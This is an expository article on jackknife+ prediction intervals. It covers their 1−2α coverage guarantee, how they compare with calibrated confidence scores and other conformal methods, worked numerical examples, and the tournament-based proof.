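# Jackknife+ prediction intervals, and how their coverage guarantee compares with calibrated confidence scores

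## What do a calibrated confidence and a prediction interval each promise?

The jackknife+ is a statistical method for putting a range of values around a prediction to show how far off it may be. It takes any procedure that learns from past examples to predict a number, reruns it once for each example with that example left out, and uses the resulting errors to set the range. Barber, Candès and colleagues introduced the method in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2020) and proved that the range contains the true value with at least a known probability, whatever distribution the data come from. A confidence score, a more familiar way to express doubt, is a single percentage attached to an answer, such as the 70% in a forecast of rain. Users often want such scores to be calibrated, meaning that it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The percentage in a 90% interval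 measures something different from the percentage in a 90% score, though the two are easily confused.

Suppose a model trained on past sales predicts a price of $400,000 for a house. A prediction interval adds a range computed from the data, such as $350,000 to $450,000, with the claim that such ranges contain the true price 90% of the time. If a model instead uses a patient's records to predict whether the patient has a certain disease, the natural addition is a confidence score, such as 0.8 for "yes". A diagnosis can also come with a prediction set, which is a list of the answers that remain plausible. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, uses both probabilities and prediction sets. In its worked illustration, the models give one participant a probability of 0.60 for Parkinson's disease, 0.30 for atypical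 parkinsonism and 0.10 for being a healthy control. The study's prediction sets can contain one, two or all three of these categories.

### What each percentage counts

Write X for the features of a case (floor area, symptoms), Y for the outcome, and f(X) for the score. For a yes-or-no question Y is 1 or 0, and the score is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every score p that occurs.

If scores are calibrated, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases with score p. Meteorologists first studied this property to judge rain forecasts, according to *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020). The probability is for a new case drawn from the population, with the scoring function f held fixed, and it is an average over all cases with the same score. Of the patients with a calibrated score of 0.8, 80% have the disease, but an individual patient's chance,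 given everything in the record, may be quite different.

For a prediction interval or set C(X), the corresponding quantity is coverage, the probability that C(X) contains Y. The user picks a rate of misses to aim for, α (0.1 for a 90% interval). With n training cases and a new case numbered n + 1, the usual guarantee is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability here covers the training data as well as the new case, since a different sample of past sales would have produced a different model and different intervals. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with fresh sales, a newly fitted model and an interval for one new house, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the house's price. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because it is an average over possible training sets and houses, not a guarantee for the particular training data or house at hand.

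Marginal coverage is an average over everyone, so it can hide large differences between groups. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives an example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. If everyone in A has the disease and nobody in B does, a score of 0.9 for every person is perfectly calibrated.

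Selecting cases affects the two guarantees differently. Calibration holds at each score separately, so a doctor who follows up only the patients with scores above 0.8 will still find the disease about as often as their scores indicate. Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so it can fail for the selected ones. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) reports an example in which ordinary 90% intervals missed far more than 10% of the true prices among houses selected for their high predicted prices.

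Either guarantee can also hold for a useless prediction. If 3% of patients have a disease, a forecast of 0.03 for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. Gupta and colleagues prove that a score is calibrated exactly when there is some way of grouping cases so that each case's score equals the average outcome in its group. The finest grouping gives each case its true probability, the coarsest gives every case the overall average, and both are calibrated. Similarly, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always covers the outcome. Requiring coverage of exactly 90% doesn't rule out useless intervals, because a method could return the whole number line at random 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Users therefore also need to check how much the scores vary from case to case, or how narrow the intervals are.

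Even a good prediction set can give a user little information about a yes-or-no question. Gupta and colleagues consider an outcome that is a fair coin toss whatever the features. The calibrated score is 0.5, which is the exact probability of each answer. Prediction sets with 90% coverage, however, can contain a single answer in at most 20% of cases, because half of those answers will be wrong and no more than 10% of all the sets may miss the outcome. In the other 80% of cases, the set must contain both yes and no.

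### Exchangeable data and a rule for quantiles

Proofs of coverage assume only that the cases in the data are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, though they are not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. House sales listed by date during a boom are not exchangeable, because later sales tend to have higher prices. The proofs use the fact that if several numbers are exchangeable and no two are equal, each is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

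Some methods, including the jackknife+, also require a symmetric fitting algorithm, one whose result does not depend on the order of the training points. Least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, is symmetric. An asymmetric procedure, such as one that gives extra weight to the last points in the file, could produce errors that are not exchangeable even when the data are.

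To set the width of an interval, Barber and colleagues rank the n past errors in increasing order and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new case's error will also have a place in the ranking. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1, so with 99 errors the rule picks the 90th smallest, and with nine it picks the ninth, which is the largest. With eight errors it calls for the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the value is infinite by convention, as it is whenever α is below 1/(n + 1). No finite value taken from the eight errors could keep the misses down to 10%, because a ninth error will exceed all eight with probability 1/9, or about 11%.

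### Why errors on the training data are too small

The simplest interval, called the naive interval, uses the model's errors on its own training data. The fitted model μ̂ predicts μ̂(x) for a case with features x. The interval is μ̂(x) plus or minus a quantile of the absolute residuals |Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)| on the n training points, using the quantile rule above.

These intervals typically miss too often because the fitting procedure adjusts μ̂ to the training points, including their noise, but not to the new point. An extreme case is a model that predicts each house's price to be that of the most similar house in its training data. Each training house is most similar to itself, so every training residual is zero and the interval has no width.

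Barber and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with least squares, 100 training points and a target coverage of 90%. The naive interval's coverage fell steeply as they raised the number of features from 5 to 200. With 100 or more features, the model could fit all 100 points exactly, so the intervals had zero width and zero coverage. Naive intervals also fell short of the target in some of their tests on real data, which included crime rates and the use of medical services.

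### Holding data back, or refitting for every candidate

Conformal prediction methods avoid this problem by ranking a new case's error among errors that are comparable with it. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began developing these methods in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Split conformal prediction, the version that needs the least computation, works as follows.

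1. Divide the data at random into two parts and fit the model μ̂ on the first part only.
2. Compute the absolute error of μ̂ on each of the m points in the second part, the held-out set.
3. Let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of these errors.
4. For a new case with features x, output the interval from μ̂(x) − q to μ̂(x) + q.

(The conformal literature often calls the held-out set a "calibration set", which has nothing to do with calibrated scores.)

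This interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α if the m held-out points and the new point are exchangeable given the first part of the data. Fixing that first part also fixes the function μ̂, so the m + 1 errors are exchangeable too, and the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to m + 1. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is at most the k-th smallest held-out error, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉. This happens when the new error has rank k or lower, which has probability k/(m + 1), at least 1 − α. With 99 held-out points and α = 0.1, the probability is 90/100, exactly 1 − α. Ties between errors can only raise the probability.

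The argument holds however μ̂ was fitted and however poorly it predicts. A bad model makes large errors on the held-out set, so the intervals are wide. The same method works for classification. Angelopoulos and Bates take an image classifier and about 500 held-out images, and define the error on an image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. These sets reach their coverage even if the classifier's probabilities are not calibrated.

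Splitting the data usually makes the model's errors larger, because the held-out points are not used to fit it. In the simulation by Barber and colleagues, split conformal prediction fitted its models on 50 of the 100 points, and its intervals grew very long when the number of features was near 50, where least squares on 50 points becomes unstable. On the real data, with 200 training points, its intervals were sometimes about as short as those of the jackknife+ and sometimes significantly wider. Holding out fewer points improves the model, but q then depends on only a few errors and varies a great deal from one sample to the next. The intervals also depend on the random split, so two analysts with the same data can get different intervals.

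Full conformal prediction holds out no data. To test whether a candidate value y belongs in the prediction set, it adds the new case to the training data with y as its outcome and refits the model on all n + 1 points. It keeps y if the new case's residual is no larger than the quantile of the other n residuals. These are again training residuals, but the model is now fitted to the new case in the same way as the others. When y is the true value, a symmetric algorithm makes all n + 1 residuals exchangeable, so the rank argument again gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

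Full conformal prediction requires a lot of computation because it must refit the model for every new case and every candidate value, or in practice every value on a fine grid. For 1,000 houses and a grid of 100 prices, that means 100,000 fits, while split conformal prediction needs one. Shortcuts exist for a few procedures, such as linear and ridge regression. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) points out that the refitting is infeasible for deep neural networks. Work on faster approximations continues, for instance in *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026). Overfitting can also make full conformal prediction uninformative. If least squares has more features than training points, it fits every candidate perfectly, so all residuals are zero and the method cannot rule out any value.

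Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, had already described choosing among such methods as a tradeoff between the length of the intervals and the computation they require. The jackknife+ sits between the two extremes, and *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) also places it there. It fits n models, each on all the training points but one, so every point is used both to fit models and to measure error. With 200 past sales, it needs 200 fits, regardless of how many houses then need a prediction. In exchange, its guarantee is weaker. For a target coverage of 1 − α, Barber and colleagues could prove only that coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

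## How does the jackknife+ build its interval?

The jackknife+ modifies an older method, the jackknife. Both methods fit one model for each training point left out and measure error in the same way, but they apply those errors to different predictions for a new case.

### The older jackknife interval

Suppose an estate agent has records of 200 house sales. The jackknife removes the first sale, fits a model to the other 199 and records how far the model's prediction for the missing house is from the actual price. It then puts that sale back, removes the second one, and continues through the list. Write μ̂₋ᵢ for the leave-one-out model, fitted to every training point except point i. Its leave-one-out residual is its absolute error on that point:

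Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.

One further fit, on all n points, produces the full model μ̂. For a new case with features x, the jackknife interval is

μ̂(x) ± q, where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of R₁, …, Rₙ.

With 200 sales and α = 0.1, q is the 181st smallest residual. If q is $45,000 and the full model predicts $400,000, the interval runs from $355,000 to $445,000.

Each house's residual here comes from a model trained without that house, so overfitting does not shrink the residuals as it does in the naive interval. For the model that copies the price of the most similar house, each residual is now the price gap between a house and the most similar other house, instead of zero.

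Statisticians were leaving out points one at a time long before they used the idea for prediction intervals. Maurice Quenouille did so in 1949 to reduce bias, the tendency of an estimate to be too high or too low on average. John Tukey extended the technique in 1958 and named it after the folding knife, a rough tool that will do many jobs. Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, credit Tukey with the jackknife estimate of standard error, which is

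√[ ((n − 1)/n) · Σᵢ (θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̄)² ].

Here θ̂₋ᵢ is an estimate, such as an average, computed without point i, and θ̄ is the mean of the n estimates. The formula measures how much removing a point changes the estimate, but it doesn't compare any estimate with the missing point.

That comparison is the basis of cross-validation. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the leave-one-out form to work in the 1960s on sorting cases into groups, and credits Frederick Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general description, in 1968. They wrote that testing a model on each case after fitting it to the rest "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone and Seymour Geisser independently extended the method by using the leave-one-out errors to choose a predictor as well as to assess it. Stone also warned readers not to confuse cross-validation with the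 jackknife, which was distinguished by its use of artificial "pseudovalues" to reduce bias. According to Barber and colleagues, the modern literature nonetheless uses "jackknife" for methods like the interval above, which early authors generally called "cross-validation".

Methods for prediction intervals developed more slowly than methods for single predictions. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) mentioned several attempts to extend the approach to intervals, including one by Ronald Butler and Edward Rothman, but thought it unclear how satisfactory any of them were. In 1980 Butler and Rothman published a general method that uses leave-one-out errors to choose the best interval from a family fixed in advance. They studied its coverage with simulations and large-sample approximations. Geisser had already noted that exact theory is difficult partly because leave-one-out residuals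 depend on one another, since each point helps fit the models that predict the others.

Another problem with the jackknife interval is that its errors come from models fitted to n − 1 points, while its prediction comes from a model fitted to all n. The full model's error on the new case therefore isn't quite comparable with the leave-one-out errors. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) gives this as the intuitive reason why the jackknife can have no guarantee without further assumptions. Stone had noted that leave-one-out errors strictly describe the smaller models, but thought this a minor drawback worth accepting for realism. Leaving out one point in 200 usually makes little difference, but with some fitting procedures it can change the prediction a great deal.

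### What the jackknife+ changes

The jackknife+ removes the mismatch by attaching each residual to a prediction from the same model that produced it. The procedure is as follows.

1. For each i from 1 to n, fit the leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ to all the training points except point i.
2. Compute its residual on the missing point, Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.
3. For a new case with features x, compute all n predictions μ̂₋₁(x), …, μ̂₋ₙ(x).
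4. From each prediction, form a lower end μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and an upper end μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.
5. Output the interval from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest lower end to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest upper end.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With 200 sales and α = 0.1, the interval runs from the 20th smallest lower end to the 181st smallest upper end, so if there are no ties, 19 lower ends lie below it and 19 upper ends lie above it. As before, the limits are infinite if α is below 1/(n + 1). The agent does the first two steps only once, but must keep all 200 models because each new house has to go through every one.

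The jackknife interval differs only in using μ̂(x) instead of μ̂₋ᵢ(x) in steps 3 to 5. The difference matters because μ̂₋ᵢ was trained on neither sale i nor the new house, so its errors on the two are comparable. This symmetry makes the 1 − 2α guarantee possible.

Each upper end can also be written as

μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ = μ̂(x) + [μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − μ̂(x)] + Rᵢ.

The term in square brackets is how much the prediction changes when point i is left out, which is the kind of change Tukey's standard error measures. The last term is a cross-validation error. The jackknife+ interval uses both terms, while the jackknife interval uses only the error. If leaving out a point barely changes any prediction, the two intervals are almost identical.

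The movement also makes the width of the interval depend on the new case. A jackknife interval has the same width, 2q, for every house. In the jackknife+, the residuals are also the same for every house, but the n predictions may be close together for one house and far apart for another. Straight lines fitted to sales of ordinary-sized houses give similar prices for another such house and spread apart for a mansion, so the mansion tends to get a wider interval. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' outcomes when one input may be known only to exceed some value, describes the leave-one-out predictions as n centres for the new patient. It notes that, because of these centres, the half-length of the interval can be expected to vary widely between patients. The extra width reflects differences among the models' predictions. If mansion prices are harder to predict but the models give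 similar predictions for them, the jackknife+ does not widen the interval.

The interval has n centres, so it need not be symmetric around any one prediction. Barber and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an interval around the median of the leave-one-out predictions, which it always contains if α is at most 1/2. Residuals are never negative, so every upper end is at least as large as its own prediction. The interval's upper limit, which is the k-th smallest upper end, is therefore at least the k-th smallest prediction. The rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ is at least (n + 1)/2, so that prediction is at or above the median. The same argument in reverse puts the lower limit at or below the median. This argument does not apply to the full model's prediction, so an agent who quotes that prediction next to a jackknife+ interval may find it off-centre or, with a very erratic fitting procedure, outside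 the interval.

### A worked example with nine numbers

Suppose the training responses are 1, 2, …, 9, and the model ignores all features and predicts the mean of its training responses. The full model predicts 5 for every new case. The leave-one-out model trained without response i predicts (45 − i)/8, because the other eight responses sum to 45 − i. The table lists all nine leave-one-out models.

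| Response left out | Prediction | Residual | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.375 | 3.375 | 2 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5.125 | 1.125 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.875 | 1.125 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 7 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 4.625 | 3.375 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |

With α = 0.2, the target coverage is 80%. Since n + 1 is 10, the jackknife+ uses the 2nd smallest lower end and the 8th smallest upper end. In increasing order, the lower ends are 0, 1, 1.25, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.75, 4 and 5, so the lower limit is 1. The upper ends are 5, 6, 6.25, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.75, 9 and 10, so the upper limit is 9 and the jackknife+ interval is [1, 9].

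The jackknife interval is the full model's prediction, 5, plus or minus the 8th smallest residual, 4.5, which gives [0.5, 9.5].

The jackknife+ interval is shorter here because leaving out a point changes the prediction. Leaving out the 1 raises the prediction from 5 to 5.5, and subtracting the residual of 4.5 gives 1. The jackknife subtracts the same 4.5 from 5, which gives 0.5. The jackknife+ interval isn't always shorter. In tests by Barber and colleagues on real data, it was slightly wider than the jackknife interval in some settings, mainly those where the models were more sensitive to losing a point.

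The example also shows why a standard error can't serve as a prediction interval. Tukey's formula, applied to the nine leave-one-out means, gives a standard error of about 0.91. This measures the uncertainty in the mean, and the range 5 ± 0.91 contains only one of the nine responses.

### Jackknife-minmax, for a stronger guarantee

Some users may want a guarantee of the full 1 − α. For them, Barber and colleagues define a more cautious version called jackknife-minmax. It takes the smallest and largest of the leave-one-out predictions and extends them outwards by q, the same residual quantile as in the jackknife:

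[ minᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − q, maxᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + q ].

In the example, the smallest prediction is 4.5, the largest is 5.5 and q is 4.5, so the jackknife-minmax interval is [0, 10]. A jackknife-minmax interval always contains the jackknife+ interval from the same data, because using the largest prediction throughout can't lower the upper end, and using the smallest throughout can't raise the lower end.

Jackknife-minmax has the stronger guarantee, but a single odd model can stretch its interval. Suppose that 199 of the agent's 200 models predict about $400,000 for a new house, and the remaining one predicts $700,000. Jackknife-minmax sets its upper end by adding q to the $700,000. The jackknife+ leaves out the 19 largest upper ends, so the odd prediction has almost no effect. In the simulation with least squares, jackknife-minmax typically covered more than the target of 90% whatever the number of features,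 and Barber and colleagues judge it generally too conservative in practice. However, *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* proves that in one special linear model with many features, the jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax intervals become equivalent as the data grow.

Running the jackknife+ with α/2 in place of α also guarantees coverage of 1 − α, because its guarantee at level α is 1 − 2α. For the nine numbers, α becomes 0.1, so the interval runs from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end, which is again [0, 10]. In general, jackknife-minmax and the jackknife+ at α/2 give different intervals. If the leave-one-out predictions for the new case are all the same, jackknife-minmax gives the same interval as the jackknife+ at the original α, so it is never wider than the jackknife+ at α/2. If a few of the predictions are far from the rest, the jackknife+ interval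 at α/2 can be much shorter than the jackknife-minmax interval.

### Signed residuals, for skewed outcomes

Absolute residuals treat overestimates and underestimates alike. This suits errors that are roughly symmetric, but many outcomes, such as medical costs, have a long tail on one side. The asymmetric jackknife+ keeps the sign of each error:

Sᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ).

The asymmetric version of the jackknife+ adds each signed residual Sᵢ to the matching leave-one-out prediction, which gives n values μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Sᵢ. The user splits α into α₋ for misses below the interval and α₊ for misses above it. The interval runs from the ⌊α₋(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value to the ⌈(1 − α₊)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest. Coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α. The older jackknife also has an asymmetric version, which adds the same two quantiles of S₁, …, Sₙ to the full model's prediction.

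If the 9 in the worked example is replaced by 36 and α stays at 0.2, the symmetric jackknife+ interval becomes [1, 16.75]. Its upper limit comes from the model fitted without the 1, which predicts 8.875, or 7.875 too high. The symmetric method adds this error on the upper side as well, even though the prediction was already too high. With α₋ = α₊ = 0.1, the asymmetric interval is [1, 36], and its upper limit comes from the one response that a model badly underestimated.

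The symmetric version keeps its coverage guarantee for skewed data, but its misses may fall mostly on one side. Signed residuals are useful when the direction of a miss matters, for instance to a hospital that can absorb a bill lower than predicted more easily than a higher one. They need more data because α is split between the two sides. A 90% interval with α₋ = α₊ = 0.05 needs at least 19 training points to have finite limits, compared with nine for the symmetric version.

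Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, present the asymmetric version for polynomial models that stand in for slow engineering simulations. They put α/2 on each side because an unequal split would depend on the distribution of the residuals and need manual tuning. Transforming the outcome before fitting can also address skewness. Barber and colleagues predicted the logarithm of one plus the outcome for the number of comments on a blog post and for people's use of medical services. Converting the limits back to the original scale doesn't change whether the interval contains the outcome, and it stretches the upper side more than the lower.

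## Why does it cover at least 1 − 2α of the time, whatever the data?

Suppose the n training cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the fitting algorithm is symmetric. Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ interval C(Xₙ₊₁) then satisfies

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − 2α.

An interval with a 90% coverage target therefore has at least 80% coverage. The theorem doesn't require a large sample, a particular distribution or a model that predicts well. The proof is mostly a counting argument in which the n + 1 points are players in a tournament. The interval can miss only when the new case wins an unusually large number of games.

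### The tournament

Call the new case point n + 1, and imagine that its outcome is known. Take any two of the n + 1 points, i and j, and fit the model to the other n − 1. Write μ̃₋ᵢⱼ for this model. Its residuals on the two points that it did not see are

Rᵢⱼ = |Yᵢ − μ̃₋ᵢⱼ(Xᵢ)| and Rⱼᵢ = |Yⱼ − μ̃₋ᵢⱼ(Xⱼ)|.

The point with the larger residual wins the game, so the harder point to predict wins. If the residuals are equal, neither wins. Every point plays n games, one against each of the others.

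When one of the two players is the new case, the model fitted without either player is the leave-one-out model μ̂₋ᵢ. The new case's n games therefore use exactly the n models that the jackknife+ fits. An estate agent with 200 past sales and one new house has 201 points, giving 20,100 games, but fits models for only 200 of them. The other games are used only in the proof, to treat the training points and the new case alike.

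Barber and colleagues call a point "strange" if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) games. With 200 sales and α = 0.1, a strange point must win at least 181 of its 200 games.

**Step 1 is to show that the new case is strange whenever the interval misses its outcome.** Suppose the outcome lies above the interval. The upper limit is the k-th smallest of the upper ends μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, so the outcome exceeds at least k of them. For each upper end it exceeds, the model μ̂₋ᵢ is wrong by more than Rᵢ on the new case and by exactly Rᵢ on point i, so the new case beats point i. The new case therefore wins at least k games, which makes it strange.

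The same argument works for an outcome below the interval. The lower limit is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest lower end, so n + 1 − ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ = k of the lower ends are at or above it. The outcome is below all of these, so the new case beats the k corresponding points.

For the training responses 1, 2, …, 9 and the model that predicts the mean, the jackknife+ interval at α = 0.2 was [1, 9]. A point is strange here if it has at least eight wins. A new value of 9.5 exceeds eight of the nine upper ends, so it beats every training response except 1 and is strange, while 8.9 exceeds only seven and isn't strange.

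**Step 2: few points can be strange.** A strange point wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n games, so the number of games it fails to win is at most

n − (1 − α)(n + 1) = α(n + 1) − 1.

Let s be the number of strange points. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each game has at least one player who fails to win. Sort these games by that player, choosing either one after a tie. There are s possible players, and each accounts for at most α(n + 1) − 1 games. Hence

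s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s · (α(n + 1) − 1).

Dividing by s and rearranging gives

s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1.

This limit involves no probability and holds for every data set. Barber and colleagues say it essentially follows from a theorem about tournaments that H. G. Landau published in 1953.

**Step 3: the new case is no more likely to be strange than any other point.** Because the algorithm is symmetric, each model μ̃₋ᵢⱼ depends only on which points it was fitted to, so relabelling the points simply relabels the players in the table of results. The points are exchangeable, so all n + 1 of them are equally likely to be strange, and

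P(the new case is strange) = E[s]/(n + 1) ≤ (2α(n + 1) − 1)/(n + 1) < 2α.

By step 1, the interval misses only if the new case is strange, so it misses with probability below 2α. (If α is below 1/(n + 1), the interval is infinite and never misses.)

The asymmetric jackknife+ needs two tournaments because it treats misses above and below the interval separately. The point with the higher signed error wins in one, and the point with the lower signed error wins in the other. The same counting argument shows that the chance of a miss is at most 2α₊ above and 2α₋ below, for a total of at most 2α.

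### What the proof needs from the fitting procedure

The proof requires each game's model to treat its two players alike. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, show how an analyst can break this condition by accident. In one example, they estimate what California's cigarette sales would have been in 1995 without Proposition 99, a tobacco-control measure. California is the new case, and 38 other states are the training points.

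Suppose the analyst uses cross-validation on the 38 states to choose a model setting, then keeps that setting in every refit. The setting depends on those states' outcomes but not on California's. A model fitted without Nevada then still contains some information about Nevada, so Nevada's residual is no longer comparable with California's. Liu and Xu recommend fixing such settings in advance or choosing them by a rule that treats all the units alike. Repeating the choice inside every leave-one-out fit also works, because the choice then becomes part of the symmetric algorithm.

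### A sharper guarantee for small samples

The count in step 2 gives a slightly better guarantee than 1 − 2α, because the number of wins is always whole. Let q = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and suppose q is at least 1. A strange point can fail to win at most q − 1 games, so at most 2q − 1 points are strange, and coverage is at least

1 − (2q − 1)/(n + 1).

Liu and Xu state the guarantee in this form. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, q is 2, so a strange point can fail to win at most one game. Three strange points play three games among themselves, so each can lose one. Four strange points would play six games among themselves, but they can lose only four in total. So at most three of the ten points are strange, and coverage is at least 70%, compared with 60% from the general formula.

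The table gives the sharper guarantee for α = 0.1.

| Training points | Strange points, at most | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| 19 | 3 of 20 | 85% |
| 99 | 19 of 100 | 81% |
| 999 | 199 of 1,000 | 80.1% |

In the first row, the guarantee equals the target. When q is 1, a strange point must win all its games, so there can be at most one, because two points can't both win the game between them. The interval from the smallest lower end to the largest upper end therefore covers the new outcome with probability at least n/(n + 1).

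The sharper formula also helps users who want guaranteed coverage of the full 1 − α. Running the jackknife+ at α/2 achieves this but can make the interval wider than necessary. Liu and Xu instead pick the largest q for which (2q − 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. With 38 training states and a required coverage of 90%, q is 2, which guarantees about 92%. Halving α to 0.05 would give q = 1 and an interval that runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end.

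With few training points, the guarantee can take only a few values, since raising q by one lowers it by 2/(n + 1). *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024), by Lei and Sudijono, describes the jackknife+ as essentially the inversion of a leave-one-out test. An analyst tries each possible outcome for the new case and rejects those that would make it win too many games. The test's p-value, a measure of how surprising an outcome would be, can only be a multiple of one over the number of points. Lei and Sudijono get finer p-values by leaving out the new case together with two other points at a time. Liu and Xu find that the guaranteed coverage moves in steps of 1/(n + 1) however fine the p-values are.

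### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Full conformal prediction guarantees coverage of 1 − α, and its proof can also use a tournament. In that tournament, every residual comes from one model fitted to all n + 1 points. Each point therefore has the same residual in all its games, so the points form a single ranking from easiest to hardest to predict.

When residuals are compared on a single scale, at most α(n + 1) points can be strange. The strange point with the smallest residual can't beat any other strange point, so all its wins are against points that are not strange. It has at least (1 − α)(n + 1) wins, so at least that many points are not strange, leaving at most α(n + 1) that are.

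In the jackknife+ tournament, each pair of points has its own model, so a point's residual depends on its opponent. Results can therefore form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle spreads the losses among its points, so more of them can reach the number of wins that makes a point strange.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a tournament of ten points and α = 0.4, in which a point is strange if it has at least six wins. Seven of the points sit in a circle, and each beats the next three clockwise as well as all three points outside the circle. All seven have six wins and are strange, which is the maximum of 2α(n + 1) − 1. If the points were ranked on a single scale, at most four could be strange.

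Some fitting procedures, such as predicting the mean, never produce circles. With the mean, the winner of each game is the point farther from the mean of the other n − 1 points. That point is also farther from the mean of all n + 1 points, because including the two players moves the mean towards their midpoint but never past it. All the points can therefore be ranked by their distance from the overall mean, and the jackknife+ with this model has coverage of at least 1 − α. For the nine numbers, the guarantee at α = 0.2 rises from 70% to 80%.

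Another argument gets the factor of 2 from averaging p-values. A valid p-value falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. Cross-conformal prediction, a close relative of the jackknife+, divides the training data into groups, compares the new case with each group to get a p-value, and essentially averages the results. Vovk (2020), in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*, notes that one must multiply such an average by 2 to guarantee that it is valid.

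Averaging two valid p-values can double the chance of a result at or below a threshold t. Suppose the first p-value, P, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second is 2t − P when P is below 2t and P otherwise. Each is valid alone, but their average is at or below t with probability 2t. According to Barber and colleagues, though, the averaging argument gives no meaningful guarantee when every group contains a single point, so the proof for the jackknife+ needs the tournament argument.

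### Coverage can really be that low

When some points beat one another in a cycle, the interval can miss as often as the count allows. Suppose a pack has ten cards, of which seven easy cards have the outcome 0 and three hard cards, A, B and C, have the outcome 10. We shuffle the pack, use nine cards as training data and treat the tenth as the new case. The fitting algorithm has the contents of the pack built in, so it can tell from any eight cards which two are missing. It predicts 0 for every card, except that if two hard cards are missing, it predicts 10 for the loser of the pair, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

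Suppose the new card is A and α is 0.2.

- Each of the seven models fitted without an easy card predicts 0 for A and has no error on the easy card, so its upper end is 0.
- The model fitted without B predicts 0 for A and correctly predicts 10 for B, so its upper end is also 0.
- The model fitted without C predicts 10 for A and wrongly predicts 0 for C, so its upper end is 10 + 10 = 20.

The upper limit is the 8th smallest upper end, which is 0, so the interval misses A's outcome of 10. It misses B and C in the same way. It always covers an easy card, because every model predicts easy cards exactly. The coverage is therefore 70%, the guaranteed minimum for nine training points.

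The same design works for larger packs. If 2q − 1 hard cards are arranged in a circle and each beats the next q − 1, coverage is again exactly 1 − (2q − 1)/(n + 1). With 99 training cards and α = 0.1, that is 81%. No better guarantee can hold for all exchangeable data and all symmetric algorithms.

The cards are exchangeable but not independent, and the algorithm exploits this by working out which ones are missing. Barber and colleagues prove that requiring independent data would not remove the factor of 2 either. For every n of at least 2 and every α between 1/(n + 1) and 1/2, they construct a distribution and a symmetric algorithm for which the coverage of the jackknife+ is at most

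1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n).

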